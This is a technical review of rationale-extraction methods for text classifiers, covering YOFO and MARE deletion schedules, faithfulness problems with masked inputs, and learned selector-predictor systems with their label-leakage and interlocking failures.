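With u = (i − k)/d as the fraction of the deletion stage completed at layer i, three variants set the target as follows:

linear: tᵢ = 1 − (1 − s)u

exponential: tᵢ = sᵘ

logarithmic: tᵢ = ln(eˢu + e(1 − u))

The fourth variant, the cliff, drops the target straight to s. With k = 3, d = 3 and s = 0.13, the targets are:

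| Schedule | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Exponential | 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Logarithmic | 1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Cliff | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The exponential schedule deletes the most tokens at the start, while the logarithmic schedule makes its largest cut at the end. YOFO defaults to a cliff schedule, with a sharp drop after layer 9.

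Jiang and colleagues compared the three gradual schedules on the appearance aspect of the decorrelated beer reviews. Token F1 depended heavily on where the deletion took place:

| Layers that delete | Linear | Exponential | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 64.6 |
| 1–6 | 66.0 | 58.1 | 73.6 |
| 1–9 | 65.1 | 56.2 | 70.6 |
| 1–12 | 61.7 | 62.4 | 56.8 |
| 4–6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 81.1 |
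| 4–9 | 79.6 | 76.1 | 76.1 |
| 4–12 | 58.5 | 64.6 | 54.6 |
| 7–9 | 77.6 | 74.8 | 75.5 |
| 7–12 | 61.5 | 73.9 | 49.8 |
| 10–12 | 42.2 | 54.7 | 46.4 |

Deleting tokens in the middle of the model clearly works best. Precision was 91.3 per cent for the best schedule and 56.2 per cent for the worst. The models didn't all keep the same share of text, but this explains only part of the difference.

Schedules that delete gradually over layers 10–12 do poorly, even though YOFO's default also starts deleting at layer 10 and does well. The default probably does better because it is a cliff, which makes its whole cut at layer 10, while a gradual schedule makes its last deletions at layer 12. Every schedule that finishes at layer 12 does worse than every schedule that starts after layer 3 and finishes by layer 9. A late finish hurts the logarithmic schedule most, because its largest cut comes last.

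An experiment with the cliff at different layers supports the same conclusion. In one beer review, a cliff in an early layer kept "delicious" and "loved", which are positive but have nothing to do with appearance. Gates in the first layers have little context for determining which aspect a word concerns. The rationale included "pours a hazy orange", the phrase about appearance, when the cliff was at layer 9, but contained only pieces of a date and the word "hazy" when it was at layer 11.

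Jiang and colleagues attribute the late failures to the tokens' hidden states becoming much more alike in the last two layers, which makes them harder for a gate to tell apart. The label loss probably also provides a weaker training signal by then. Once the classification token has taken in the information from "hazy", deleting "hazy" or almost any other token barely changes the prediction. The experiments don't separate these two explanations.

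Of the 30 gradual schedules, the one with the highest accuracy on held-out reviews (90.1 per cent) had the lowest token F1 (42.2). The schedule with the highest F1 had an accuracy of 88.0 per cent. A researcher with only document labels, choosing by accuracy, would therefore have picked the worst schedule for finding rationales.

### Controlling only the last layer

A variant called YOFO-final needs no schedule. It applies the length penalty only to the last layer's mask, so training determines how many tokens survive in the earlier layers. On beer reviews, the model learned to delete tokens slowly in the early layers, quickly in the middle layers and slowly again near the last layer, which resembles the schedules that Jiang and colleagues designed by hand.

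| Test set and aspect | Token F1, last layer only | Token F1, full schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 89.5 | 89.2 |
| Beer, aroma | 87.4 | 91.0 |
| Beer, palate | 72.8 | 79.2 |
| Beer with a smaller share kept, appearance | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Beer with a smaller share kept, aroma | 81.6 | 79.5 |
| Beer with a smaller share kept, palate | 72.2 | 79.8 |
| Hotel, location | 58.8 | 58.0 |
| Hotel, service | 58.3 | 57.9 |
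| Hotel, cleanliness | 46.3 | 52.1 |

Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that controlling only the last layer (YOFO-final) works less well has mixed support. YOFO-final scores higher than the full schedule in five of the nine comparisons, though four of those leads are under one point and could easily be chance. For comparison, MARE's F1 varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 1.3 points. The full schedule leads by 5.8 to 7.6 points on palate and cleanliness, so it seems to matter mainly for the harder aspects.

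### Training MARE one aspect at a time

MARE has the same three-part loss and also uses a cliff after nine layers, but it has to learn several aspects. Training on all of them at once would require a label for every aspect of every review, and the hotel dataset has only one label per review. MARE therefore trains on one aspect per batch and rotates evenly through the aspects. A batch labelled for cleanliness uses only the classification token and gate parameters for cleanliness, but it also updates the transformer layers that all aspects share.

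The beer reviews have labels for all three aspects, so Jiang and colleagues could compare this with joint training:

| | All aspects together | One aspect per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24,209 MB | 19,877 MB |
| Time per pass through the training data | 34.5 minutes | 25.8 minutes |
| Token F1, appearance | 92.2 | 92.5 |
| Token F1, aroma | 90.1 | 92.0 |
| Token F1, palate | 79.2 | 82.0 |

Training MARE on one aspect per batch took 17.9 per cent less memory and 25.2 per cent less time than training it on the aspects jointly. F1 also improved slightly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that information leaks between the aspects early in joint training, before the gates can tell them apart.

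### The target share as hidden supervision

The main practical weakness of this training is that somebody has to choose the target share. In one of YOFO's two beer settings, Jiang and colleagues set it close to the share that people marked in the test set, so training used information about roughly how many words people marked, though not which ones. The models kept 18.1 per cent of the text for appearance, 15.4 for aroma and 13.2 for palate, each within one percentage point of the human share.

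That is only one number per aspect, but it has a large effect. Jiang and colleagues also trained YOFO on the correlated beer reviews with three fixed targets:

| Aspect | Share people marked | Token F1 at 10% | Token F1 at 20% | Token F1 at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 18.5% | 75.4 | 82.2 | 75.9 |
| Aroma | 15.6% | 77.5 | 85.2 | 66.8 |
| Palate | 12.4% | 67.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |

For each aspect, F1 is highest when the target share of tokens to keep is closest to the share that humans marked. For palate, raising the target from 10 to 30 per cent lowers F1 by more than 20 points. Much of this drop occurs because the share of tokens kept limits the highest possible F1. Keeping exactly 30 per cent limits F1 for aroma to about 68, so YOFO's 66.8 mostly reflects the target.

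Learned selectors depend just as much on the target share. In Liu and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the standard two-network system scored 48.8 on beer appearance when it kept about 10 per cent of the text and 72.1 when it kept about 20 per cent. Their improvement to that system added at most 9 points at any share. Comparisons between methods are therefore reasonably fair when all keep the same share, but the scores overstate how well any method would do on new texts that have no human marks to guide the choice of target.

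Other researchers set the share in similar ways. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) uses the average length of the human rationales, rounded to the nearest 10 per cent, or 20 per cent for datasets without them. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) adjusts its target between 0.1 and 0.3 to obtain shares of about 10, 20 or 30 per cent.

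A single target also suits individual texts poorly, since some reviews contain far more about an aspect than others. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) instead computes a length for each text, with the preset length as an upper limit. Its rationales were usually shorter than the limit, by about 20 tokens on average in one case with long texts. As with MARE, which applies no fixed quota when it is used, someone must still choose the initial number.

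Human marks can influence the other settings too. Chang and colleagues say they had too few marked reviews to set some aside for tuning. They tried five values for each setting and reported the best test result among models whose share was within two percentage points of the target, which they describe as consistent with earlier work. Jiang and colleagues don't say how they judged the penalty weights they tried. Accuracy would have been a poor guide, given the schedule experiments. It would be better to mark a small separate set of reviews, use it to choose the target share, the weights and the schedule, and count those marks as supervision.

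## What deletion assumes about the model's response to missing text

Treating the surviving tokens as the reason for a prediction makes sense only if three assumptions hold. Any token the model can drop without loss must have been unimportant, the model must respond sensibly to incomplete text, and removing a word on its own must reveal its importance. Each assumption can fail, and YOFO's default schedule makes the first especially doubtful.

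### What dropped tokens leave behind

By default, YOFO and MARE both start deleting words at layer 10. When a gate drops a word there, the nine earlier layers could already have passed its information to the classification token and the remaining words.

A toy example with two layers shows the effect. Suppose one number in each hidden state represents evidence of dirt. It starts at 1 for "filthy" and at 0 for "room" and the classification token. The attention weights are those from the earlier example of incomplete deletion, and each layer adds the weighted sum to the old value:

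| | Classification token | room | filthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1, all tokens present | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| After layer 2, "filthy" dropped | 0.51 | 0.51 | – |

The rationale is now "room", but the prediction comes from a value of 0.51 that came entirely from "filthy". The value would be zero if the gate had dropped "filthy" before layer 1, and 0.96 if it had kept the word to the end. But if 0.51 is enough for a confident prediction, keeping "filthy" barely lowers the label loss, while dropping it reduces the length penalty. MARE's hard deletion doesn't change this, because it starts at the same layer.

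A deleted word may also have counted against the prediction. In one hotel review with a negative label for service, the annotators marked the sentence "the night staff was nice although the day staff was very unpleasant". YOFO kept most of it but dropped "nice". Training encourages this because deleting a word that points to the wrong class lowers the label loss. The word may well have affected the prediction by making the model less confident.

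Deleting tokens before the first layer would keep their content out of the classification token, but when Jiang and colleagues tried this, token F1 was exceptionally low. Selecting the right tokens to delete requires context, and the layers that supply this context also spread the information that deletion is supposed to remove.

One could measure the leak directly by replacing the dropped words with other words, keeping the mask fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes. Neither the YOFO paper nor the MARE paper reports this test, and without it nobody can tell how much a YOFO prediction depends on text outside the rationale.

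### Supporting a prediction without producing it

Jiang and colleagues write that YOFO relies on the full text, and they do not claim that the dropped text had no influence. They acknowledge that learned selectors have an advantage called "certification of exclusion", meaning that the predictor cannot use words it never receives. In their looser definition, support is a yes-or-no question of whether the words back up the label, while producing a prediction means generating the label from those words.

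The relaxed definition of a rationale has some merit. A person who has read a whole review can point to one sentence that justifies a verdict without having relied on that sentence alone. Under this definition, a poor selection early in training also harms the prediction less.

But whether a text supports a label doesn't depend on how the model reached its prediction. Suppose a model predicts dissatisfaction with cleanliness because its early layers picked up the word "refund", but the final mask keeps "filthy sheets". The relaxed definition counts this rationale as a success because it supports the prediction, even though the model relied on a different word. The definition is therefore poorly suited to finding out what a classifier relies on.

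Jiang and colleagues don't always follow the definition themselves. In one beer review, the reviewer finds the beer "too sharp for my taste" but calls the bitterness in the aftertaste okay, and the label for palate is positive. YOFO kept part of this passage and predicted a negative label. Jiang and colleagues attribute the error to YOFO's failure to capture the later, more positive part of the sentence. If they mean that the rationale omits the later part, their explanation requires YOFO to predict largely from the words it keeps.

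Their best evidence that the rationales support the labels comes from a new BERT model trained and tested only on YOFO's rationales for beer appearance. It reached 86.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.1 per cent for a model that used full reviews and 75.9 per cent for always guessing the more common class. The rationales thus gave about 77 per cent of the full reviews' improvement over guessing. This shows that they contain a good deal of information about the label, but not that YOFO used them. A new classifier can also learn from arbitrary patterns in which tokens were kept, as the second network did with the hyphen in the beer review.

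Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, build a stricter test of support into training. Their model reads the full text and outputs both a class and a score for each token. It then makes a second pass over a version in which only the high-scoring tokens remain and something else replaces the others. The loss has three terms:

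total loss = label loss + λ × second-pass loss + ξ × size penalty

The second-pass loss is low when the model predicts the same class from the altered text as from the full text. On film reviews, with mask symbols in place of the missing tokens, the model kept 29 per cent of the text and predicted the same class in 98 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell by less than one point. Training takes about twice as much computation, but the trained model needs only one pass.

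YOFO has no comparable check. Even this check shows only that the kept words are enough by themselves, since the first pass can still use the rest of the text.

### Confident predictions from very little text

A test that removes words is informative only if the classifier handles the shortened text sensibly. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that classifiers can fail badly at this. Their procedure, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word and recomputes the importance of the rest for as long as the prediction stays the same. It closely resembles token deletion, except that the model has not been trained on shortened texts.

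In one example, a reading-comprehension model received a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Such results were typical. Across three tasks, the shortened questions and sentences averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. Feng and colleagues then gave 200 examples per task to crowd workers, who did much worse on most of the shortened versions:

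| Task | Human score, original | Human score, reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Questions about images | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pairs, first implies second | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Sentence pairs, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

When the workers had to choose between these versions and randomly shortened ones, they were close to evenly split.

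These tasks make the problem look somewhat worse than it is for review classification. Only the question got shorter, while the paragraph or image stayed intact, so the model could have guessed a likely answer from what remained. The models also predate BERT. But Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis, where the model has no second input to use.

A word's importance could also change abruptly during the reduction. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single supposedly unimportant word was removed.

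Researchers have recently found related problems in newer models, though the evidence varies in quality. In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) trained a ModernBERT model on 467 hospital discharge summaries to predict long stays. They wrote a short note about a patient with chest pain and created 500 versions with random words masked. The model gave 86 of them (17.2 per cent) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, and some of these had only ten tokens left.

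Miok and colleagues consider this a fundamental flaw in explanations that alter the input, but their experiment only weakly supports that claim. They give no probability for the intact note. Their sample of broken text, which scored 0.778, still mentions diabetes, a chronic disease and nitroglycerin, so a high probability may be reasonable. All the patients in the training data had kidney stones, so a note about chest pain was unusual even before masking.

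A more systematic problem is that missing text can push predictions towards one class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure this by comparing how often a model predicts each class on intact inputs and on inputs with randomly removed parts:

missingness bias = Σ q(class) × log(q(class) / p(class))

The model assigns a share p of intact inputs and a share q of incomplete inputs to a given class. If a model splits intact reviews evenly but calls 80 per cent of the incomplete ones negative, the bias is about 0.19. Sridhar and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on how much text is missing, which is a concern for rationales that keep only 10 or 20 per cent of a text.

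A default class could make rationales meaningless. If a model tends to predict "negative" whenever most of the text is deleted, almost any few words from a negative review will appear sufficient for that prediction.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without changing the model. They replace its class scores before the softmax, z, with Wz + b, and fit W and b so that the corrected prediction on an incomplete input matches the original prediction on the intact one. In tests on medical images, tables and exam questions, with Llama-3.1-8B as the language model, this often matched or beat retraining, so the bias seems easier to remove than earlier researchers had assumed. But a model can have the right overall balance of classes and still be wrongly confident about a particular fragment.

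### Why unfamiliar input distorts explanations

Peter Hase, Harry Xie and Mohit Bansal explain why these failures matter in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data. If the explanation depends on how the model responds to text unlike anything in training, it will partly reflect chance factors such as the network's random initial weights.

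One example is a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask symbol and checks how much the probability changes. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for the mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the sentiment training, so that training did not determine what the output should be. Two models trained with different random seeds could give different explanations even if they learned the same thing about every word.

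Vafa, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, describe what a sensible response to missing text would be. They work with language models that predict the next word, but the idea carries over to classifiers:

p(class | kept words) = Σ p(class | full text) × p(missing words | kept words)

The sum runs over every way of filling the gaps. If the kept words are "the room was", some completions make the review positive and others negative, so the probability should be somewhere in between. A model is compatible if its predictions on partial texts agree with this average. Ordinary training doesn't produce compatibility because it uses only complete texts.

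Vafa and colleagues tested this with an artificial language. Each text has 17 random digits, each a zero or a one, and the model has to predict which digit is in the majority. With no digits visible, the probability that ones are in the majority is 0.5. If three digits are visible and all are ones, ones are in the majority when at least 6 of the other 14 digits are also ones, which has a probability of about 0.79. The predictions of a model trained only on complete texts did not reflect this uncertainty. A model trained with some of the digits missing came close to the correct probabilities, and both models did equally well on complete texts.

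The language model GPT-2 failed in a similar way. When Vafa and colleagues gave it only the word "the", placed somewhere other than the start of the text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Further training on text with words missing fixed this.

### How far training with deletion helps

All the proposed remedies show the model incomplete text during training, but they differ in which words they remove and what the model must predict.

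Vafa and colleagues drop random words from training texts. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every training text, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens. This raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on complete ones by about 0.7 points on average. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, mask between none and all of the tokens in half of each batch. They then run a statistical test on the model's hidden states to check whether masked texts are still unfamiliar to the model, though they point out that such a test can never prove the texts are familiar.

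Feng and colleagues instead trained their models to be uncertain about the reduced texts. After this training, input reduction shortened the Tesla question to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", with a confidence of 0.52. The average reduced question grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts of the same lengths did not help. Training on random deletions may therefore not prepare a model for the odd fragments left by a search for unimportant words. However, the experiment used older models and taught uncertainty instead of the original labels.

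YOFO deletes tokens from the start of training, so its last three layers process incomplete text in every batch, and the objection largely doesn't apply to them. But the first nine layers receive only complete reviews during training. If a researcher feeds YOFO's rationale back in as a short text, the input to those nine layers is unlike their training data, just as it would be for an ordinary classifier. This complicates any faithfulness test that works this way.

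YOFO's gates also don't delete at random, which affects compatibility. Suppose "breakfast" is equally common in reviews that are satisfied and dissatisfied with cleanliness. A model trained with random gaps should predict a probability of 0.5 when given only "breakfast". But a gate at layer 10 reads hidden states that already contain information from the whole review, so it could learn to keep "breakfast" mainly in negative reviews. The later layers could then correctly treat the word as a sign of dissatisfaction with cleanliness. The prediction would be right, and the model would have been trained on many such inputs, but "breakfast" alone would still not be evidence about cleanliness.

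YOFO probably needs such codes less than a learned selector does, because its classification token already carries information from the full text. Still, training a model on text with gaps is not enough to make the remaining words meaningful.

Bassan and colleagues object that random removal is arbitrary in which words it removes and how many, and that it may remove critical ones. That is a fair concern about accuracy, but the randomness is also useful because randomly chosen gaps can't reveal the label.

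### Deleting a token or replacing it

Different ways of removing a word give the model different inputs. Cutting "not" from "not very clean" leaves "very clean", a fluent phrase with the opposite meaning, and moves the later words one position earlier. Replacing "not" with a mask symbol leaves a visible gap, "___ very clean", so the model can in principle allow for a missing word. Blocking attention to "not" hides its content but keeps the other words in their original positions.

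BERT's training partly prepares it for two ways of deleting a token: replacing it with a mask symbol and blocking attention to it. Its pre-training used mask symbols, but only for around 15 per cent of tokens. BERT was also trained with blocked positions, because software fills up short texts with padding symbols and blocks attention to them, but padding normally comes at the end of a text. A padding symbol in the middle of a text, with attention left open, is unfamiliar input.

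Hase and colleagues compared five methods on BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model. They removed a random 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens from film-review sentences and from sentence pairs, and measured how far accuracy fell. The models had no training on incomplete text:

| Method | Effect on the input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention | Other tokens ignore the slot | One of the two best |
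| Mask symbol | A symbol marks the gap | One of the two best |
| Cutting out | The text closes up | Up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Zero embedding | An empty slot remains | Up to 10.5 points worse than the mask symbol (BERT, film reviews) |
| Averaging over likely words | A language model fills the gap | Often more than 10 points worse than the best |

The poor result for averaging is surprising, since averaging is meant to approximate the compatible prediction directly. Training on incomplete texts almost eliminated the differences among the other four methods, so the choice among them matters mainly for models without that training. YOFO's attention masking is a sensible choice with or without it.

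Attention masking works for YOFO partly because the model predicts from the classification token. Some classifiers instead average the final hidden states of all tokens. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) reports that masking the input is not enough for these models because every token position still contributes to the output, so the mask has to be applied again before averaging.

The replacement also affects which rationales count as sufficient. Bassan and colleagues compared their method with Anchors and SIS, two earlier methods that search for a sufficient set of words in a trained classifier. On film reviews, they measured how often the kept words led to the same prediction when mask symbols or random tokens replaced the rest:

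| Method | Share kept | Same prediction, mask symbols | Same prediction, random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| SIS | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| Bassan and colleagues, trained with mask symbols | 29.0% | 98.1% | – |
| Bassan and colleagues, trained with random tokens | 49.7% | – | 95.7% |

Replacing the words outside the very short Anchors rationales with random tokens usually leaves the model's prediction unchanged, but replacing them with mask symbols usually changes it. A claim that some words are enough for a prediction is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what replaces the others.

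### Interchangeable words

Even a model that handles gaps perfectly can give misleading results when two words do the same job. Suppose a review calls a room both "filthy" and "disgusting", and either word is enough for a negative prediction. Let a be 1 if "filthy" is present and 0 if not, and let b do the same for "disgusting":

score = min(1, a + b)

The score is 1 when both "filthy" and "disgusting" are present. It stays at 1 if either word is removed alone but falls to 0 if both are removed, so a test that removes one word at a time would assign no importance to either word. Gradients have a related problem with such scores, called saturation.

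A length penalty favours keeping only one of the two words. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the score, plus 0.1 for each word kept. The loss is then 0.2 with both words, 0.1 with either one alone, and 1 with neither. The two single words tie for the lowest loss, so the objective doesn't favour one over the other.

The way gates learn turns this tie into an arbitrary winner. Suppose they keep the two words independently, with probabilities p and q:

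expected loss = (1 − p)(1 − q) + 0.1(p + q)

The slope with respect to p is 0.1 − (1 − q), so lowering p reduces the loss as long as q is above 0.9. Likewise, lowering q reduces the loss as long as p is above 0.9. Both probabilities start near 1, so both fall. If p happens to drop slightly below 0.9 first, the slope for q changes sign and q starts to rise, which makes p fall further. Training ends with one word always kept and the other always dropped, and random draws can decide which.

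Real gates share their parameters across all words and reviews, so their choice between the two words would be more consistent than a coin toss. YOFO's penalty also stops favouring deletion once the share of words kept reaches its target, so the model can keep both words if they fit within that target. But when they don't both fit, readers can't tell from the absence of "disgusting" in a rationale whether the model would have relied on it.

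Some methods allow for the possibility that different words in a text support the same prediction. Vafa and colleagues look for the smallest set of words that leads to the same prediction as the full text. They note that several sets may qualify, but they look for only one. Madsen and colleagues recompute every token's importance after each round of masking, so "disgusting" becomes important once "filthy" is masked.

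Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, instead search for a mask that is comprehensive as well as sufficient and compact. In the toy example, this amounts to adding the score of the removed words to the loss:

| Words kept | Lost score | Length cost | Score of removed words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
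| Either one | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

Keeping both words is now clearly best. YOFO and MARE have no such term. Adding one would require another pass over the dropped words during training, and the first nine layers would need to learn to handle incomplete text.

### Words that matter only together

Other words have an effect only in combination. If a prediction requires both words, the score is a × b, and removing either one takes it from 1 to 0. Deletion handles this case better than it handles interchangeable words, because the drop in score shows that the removed word was needed. A method that judges each word by itself has trouble here, since either word alone scores zero.

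Negation is more awkward, because one word can reverse the effect of another. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that a guest is dissatisfied with the cleanliness:

| Words present | Probability of "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| "not" | 0.55 |
| "clean" | 0.10 |
| "not clean" | 0.90 |

By itself, "clean" is strong evidence against the prediction, but after "not" it raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.90. No single importance score fits both cases, and a rationale that kept only "clean" for a dissatisfied guest would confuse readers.

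YOFO could produce this rationale. By layer 10, the slot for "clean" may represent "not clean". The gate can then drop "not" and the model will still predict correctly from that slot, but the reader sees only the word "clean". The contiguity penalty helps when the two words are neighbours, but in "not one of the rooms we saw was clean" they are eight words apart, and keeping both would add breaks to the rationale or require keeping many of the filler words between them.

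One response is to explain predictions with combinations of tokens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) evaluates pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans alongside single tokens. It tests a pair by masking both members, or by keeping both and masking everything else. Removing "filthy" and "disgusting" as a pair would reveal their joint effect, and "not" and "clean" would appear as one item. However, a review of 150 tokens has 11,175 possible pairs, and a third word for dirt would again hide the effect of the other two.

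## Learned selectors that choose text before predicting

YOFO deletes a word only after nine layers have mixed its information into the representations of the other words. A learned selector avoids this by choosing words in a separate network before classification, so the classifier never receives the dropped words. Training is harder, however, because both networks must learn from a single label, and most research on selectors since 2016 deals with the resulting failures.

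### The selector and the predictor

Lei and colleagues built the original system from recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a running state. It works in four steps:

1. The selector processes the whole review in both directions and computes a probability of keeping each word.
2. It draws a token mask z at random from these probabilities.
3. The predictor receives only the kept words and predicts the rating.
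4. Training compares the prediction with the reviewer's rating and adjusts both networks.

Each mask has a cost:

cost(z) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is large if the kept words lead to the wrong rating. The second grows with every word kept, and the third grows with every switch between keeping and dropping words, so it favours phrases. Training minimises the expected loss, which is the average over all the masks the selector might draw. Later systems mostly predict classes, so they replace the squared error with cross-entropy.

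Lei and colleagues tried two kinds of selector. One processes the text and then decides on each word separately. The other decides on the words in order and takes its earlier choices into account, so it can continue a phrase it has started. The second did only slightly better. On appearance, 96.3 per cent of the words it chose came from sentences about appearance, compared with 94.8 per cent for the first.

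### Learning from randomly drawn masks

The predictor is easy to train because, for any given mask, it is an ordinary differentiable network. The selector has the same problem as YOFO's gates, since a small change in a probability usually leaves the mask unchanged. Computing the expected loss exactly would also require summing the loss over all 2^l possible masks.

Lei and colleagues used an estimator now usually called REINFORCE, after a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams. Let p(z) be the probability that the selector draws mask z. The gradient of the expected cost is

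Σ cost(z) × ∂p(z)

where the sum runs over all masks and ∂ stands for the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters. Since ∂p(z) = p(z) × ∂log p(z), this equals

Σ p(z) × cost(z) × ∂log p(z)

This is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few random draws are enough to estimate it. The loss is used only as a number, so no gradient has to pass through the mask.

The estimates are noisy, though. Suppose a selector keeps one word with probability 0.6, and the loss is 0.2 if it keeps the word and 0.8 if it drops it. The true slope of the expected loss is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so training should raise the probability. A draw that keeps the word gives an estimate of 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33, and a draw that drops it gives −0.8 / 0.4 = −2. These average −0.6, but 60 per cent of the draws push the probability in the wrong direction. In a real review, all the words also share one loss, so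 a bad choice elsewhere can make the selector less likely to keep a useful word.

Later researchers moved to Gumbel-softmax mainly because of this noise. Bao and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax in 2018, and *Learn from A Rationalist* describes it as now a standard component of selectors.

Jasmijn Bastings, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov found another solution in 2019. They draw each mask value from a distribution that produces exact zeros, exact ones and fractions, so no rounding is needed. For each word, the selector outputs two positive numbers, a and b, which set the shape of a Kumaraswamy distribution. With u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mask value is computed in three steps:

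k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = 1.2k − 0.1

z = min(1, max(0, t))

The second line stretches the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and the third clips values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. If a and b are both 1, then k = u. A draw of 0.05 then gives t = −0.04 and a mask value of exactly 0, a draw of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.5, and a draw of 0.97 gives exactly 1. The selector can make zeros or ones more likely by changing a and b.

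All the randomness comes from u, so gradients can reach a and b through the fractional values. The probability of an exact zero also has a simple formula, so the expected number of kept words can be computed without sampling during training. The drawback is that a mask value of 0.5 passes on half of a word's embedding, so during training the predictor receives some words that are only partly selected.

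### What the exclusion guarantee covers

If the mask stays fixed, changing an unselected word cannot change the prediction. Jiang and colleagues concede that selectors provide this "certification of exclusion". Neither YOFO nor MARE offers it.

In actual use, the mask can change when the review changes. Suppose a selector picks "sheets" from "nice staff, filthy sheets" because "filthy" stands next to it. Changing "filthy" to "spotless" might lead the selector to pick "staff" instead, which could change the prediction even though "filthy" was never in the rationale. The guarantee covers only the step from rationale to label, and the selector processes every word of the review when choosing the rationale.

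The predictor can also use the positions of the kept words. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, for instance, unselected words become zero vectors before the network adds information about each word's position, so the predictor receives the kept words along with their places in the review. With two classes, the selector needs to encode only one bit to reveal the label, and it can do so with many different masks.

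### Label leakage and the complement predictor

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang et al., 2019) gives a simple example of such a code. The selector infers the label from the full text, then keeps only the first word of a negative text or the last word of a positive one. The predictor can then classify perfectly by checking which end the word came from. This rationale doesn't explain the label, but it satisfies every term of the usual objective because it is short, contiguous and sufficient.

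They call this degeneration, and argue that it could happen to any selector strong enough to guess the label. They consider it less likely with numerical ratings, which Lei and colleagues used, because ratings give the selector more feedback than classes do. The later practice of reducing ratings to two classes may therefore have made the problem worse.

Their remedy starts from the observation that a code leaves the real evidence behind. They add a third network, the complement predictor, which tries to predict the label from the words that the selector did not choose. The selector then has an extra penalty:

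gap penalty = max(0, predictor's loss − complement predictor's loss + h)

The margin h sets how much worse the complement predictor should do than the predictor. Suppose h is 0.5 and the selector uses a code. The predictor's loss might be 0.10, with the complement predictor's loss only slightly higher at 0.15 because "gross" and "cloudy" are still in the unselected text. The penalty is then 0.45. If the selector moves those words into the rationale, the complement predictor can do little better than guess, its loss rises to about 0.69, and the penalty falls to zero.

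This also helps with interchangeable words, because the complement predictor could infer the label from a second complaint about dirt left out of the rationale. But it conflicts with the length limit. In a long review full of complaints, no short rationale can contain all the evidence, so the penalty never reaches zero. Yu and colleagues prove that a rationale meeting all their conditions minimises the combined objective, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

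They also tested a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses this prediction to choose words. This improves accuracy but makes it easier for the selector to learn a code that passes the label to the predictor, because it has already predicted the label. One review called a beer's appearance "really cloudy" and "pretty gross". This selector chose ". looks", "no" and "no" without the complement predictor, and "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" with it.

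Another remedy is *FR*, the 2022 method from the paper with the hyphen example. Its selector and predictor share one encoder, so the predictor's word representations must also work for the selector, which processes the full text.

### Interlocking

A selector can also get stuck on poor words without any code. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021), explain this with a text of two sentences, of which sentence 1 is more informative. The losses in their example are:

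| | Predictor adapted to sentence 1 | Predictor adapted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Selector chooses sentence 1** | 1 | 10 |
| **Selector chooses sentence 2** | 20 | 2 |

The lowest possible loss is 1. But if training starts with sentence 2, the loss is 2, and neither network can lower it by changing alone. If only the selector switches to sentence 1, the loss rises to 10 because the predictor hasn't learned to use that sentence. If only the predictor adapts to sentence 1, the loss rises to 20 because the selector still supplies sentence 2.

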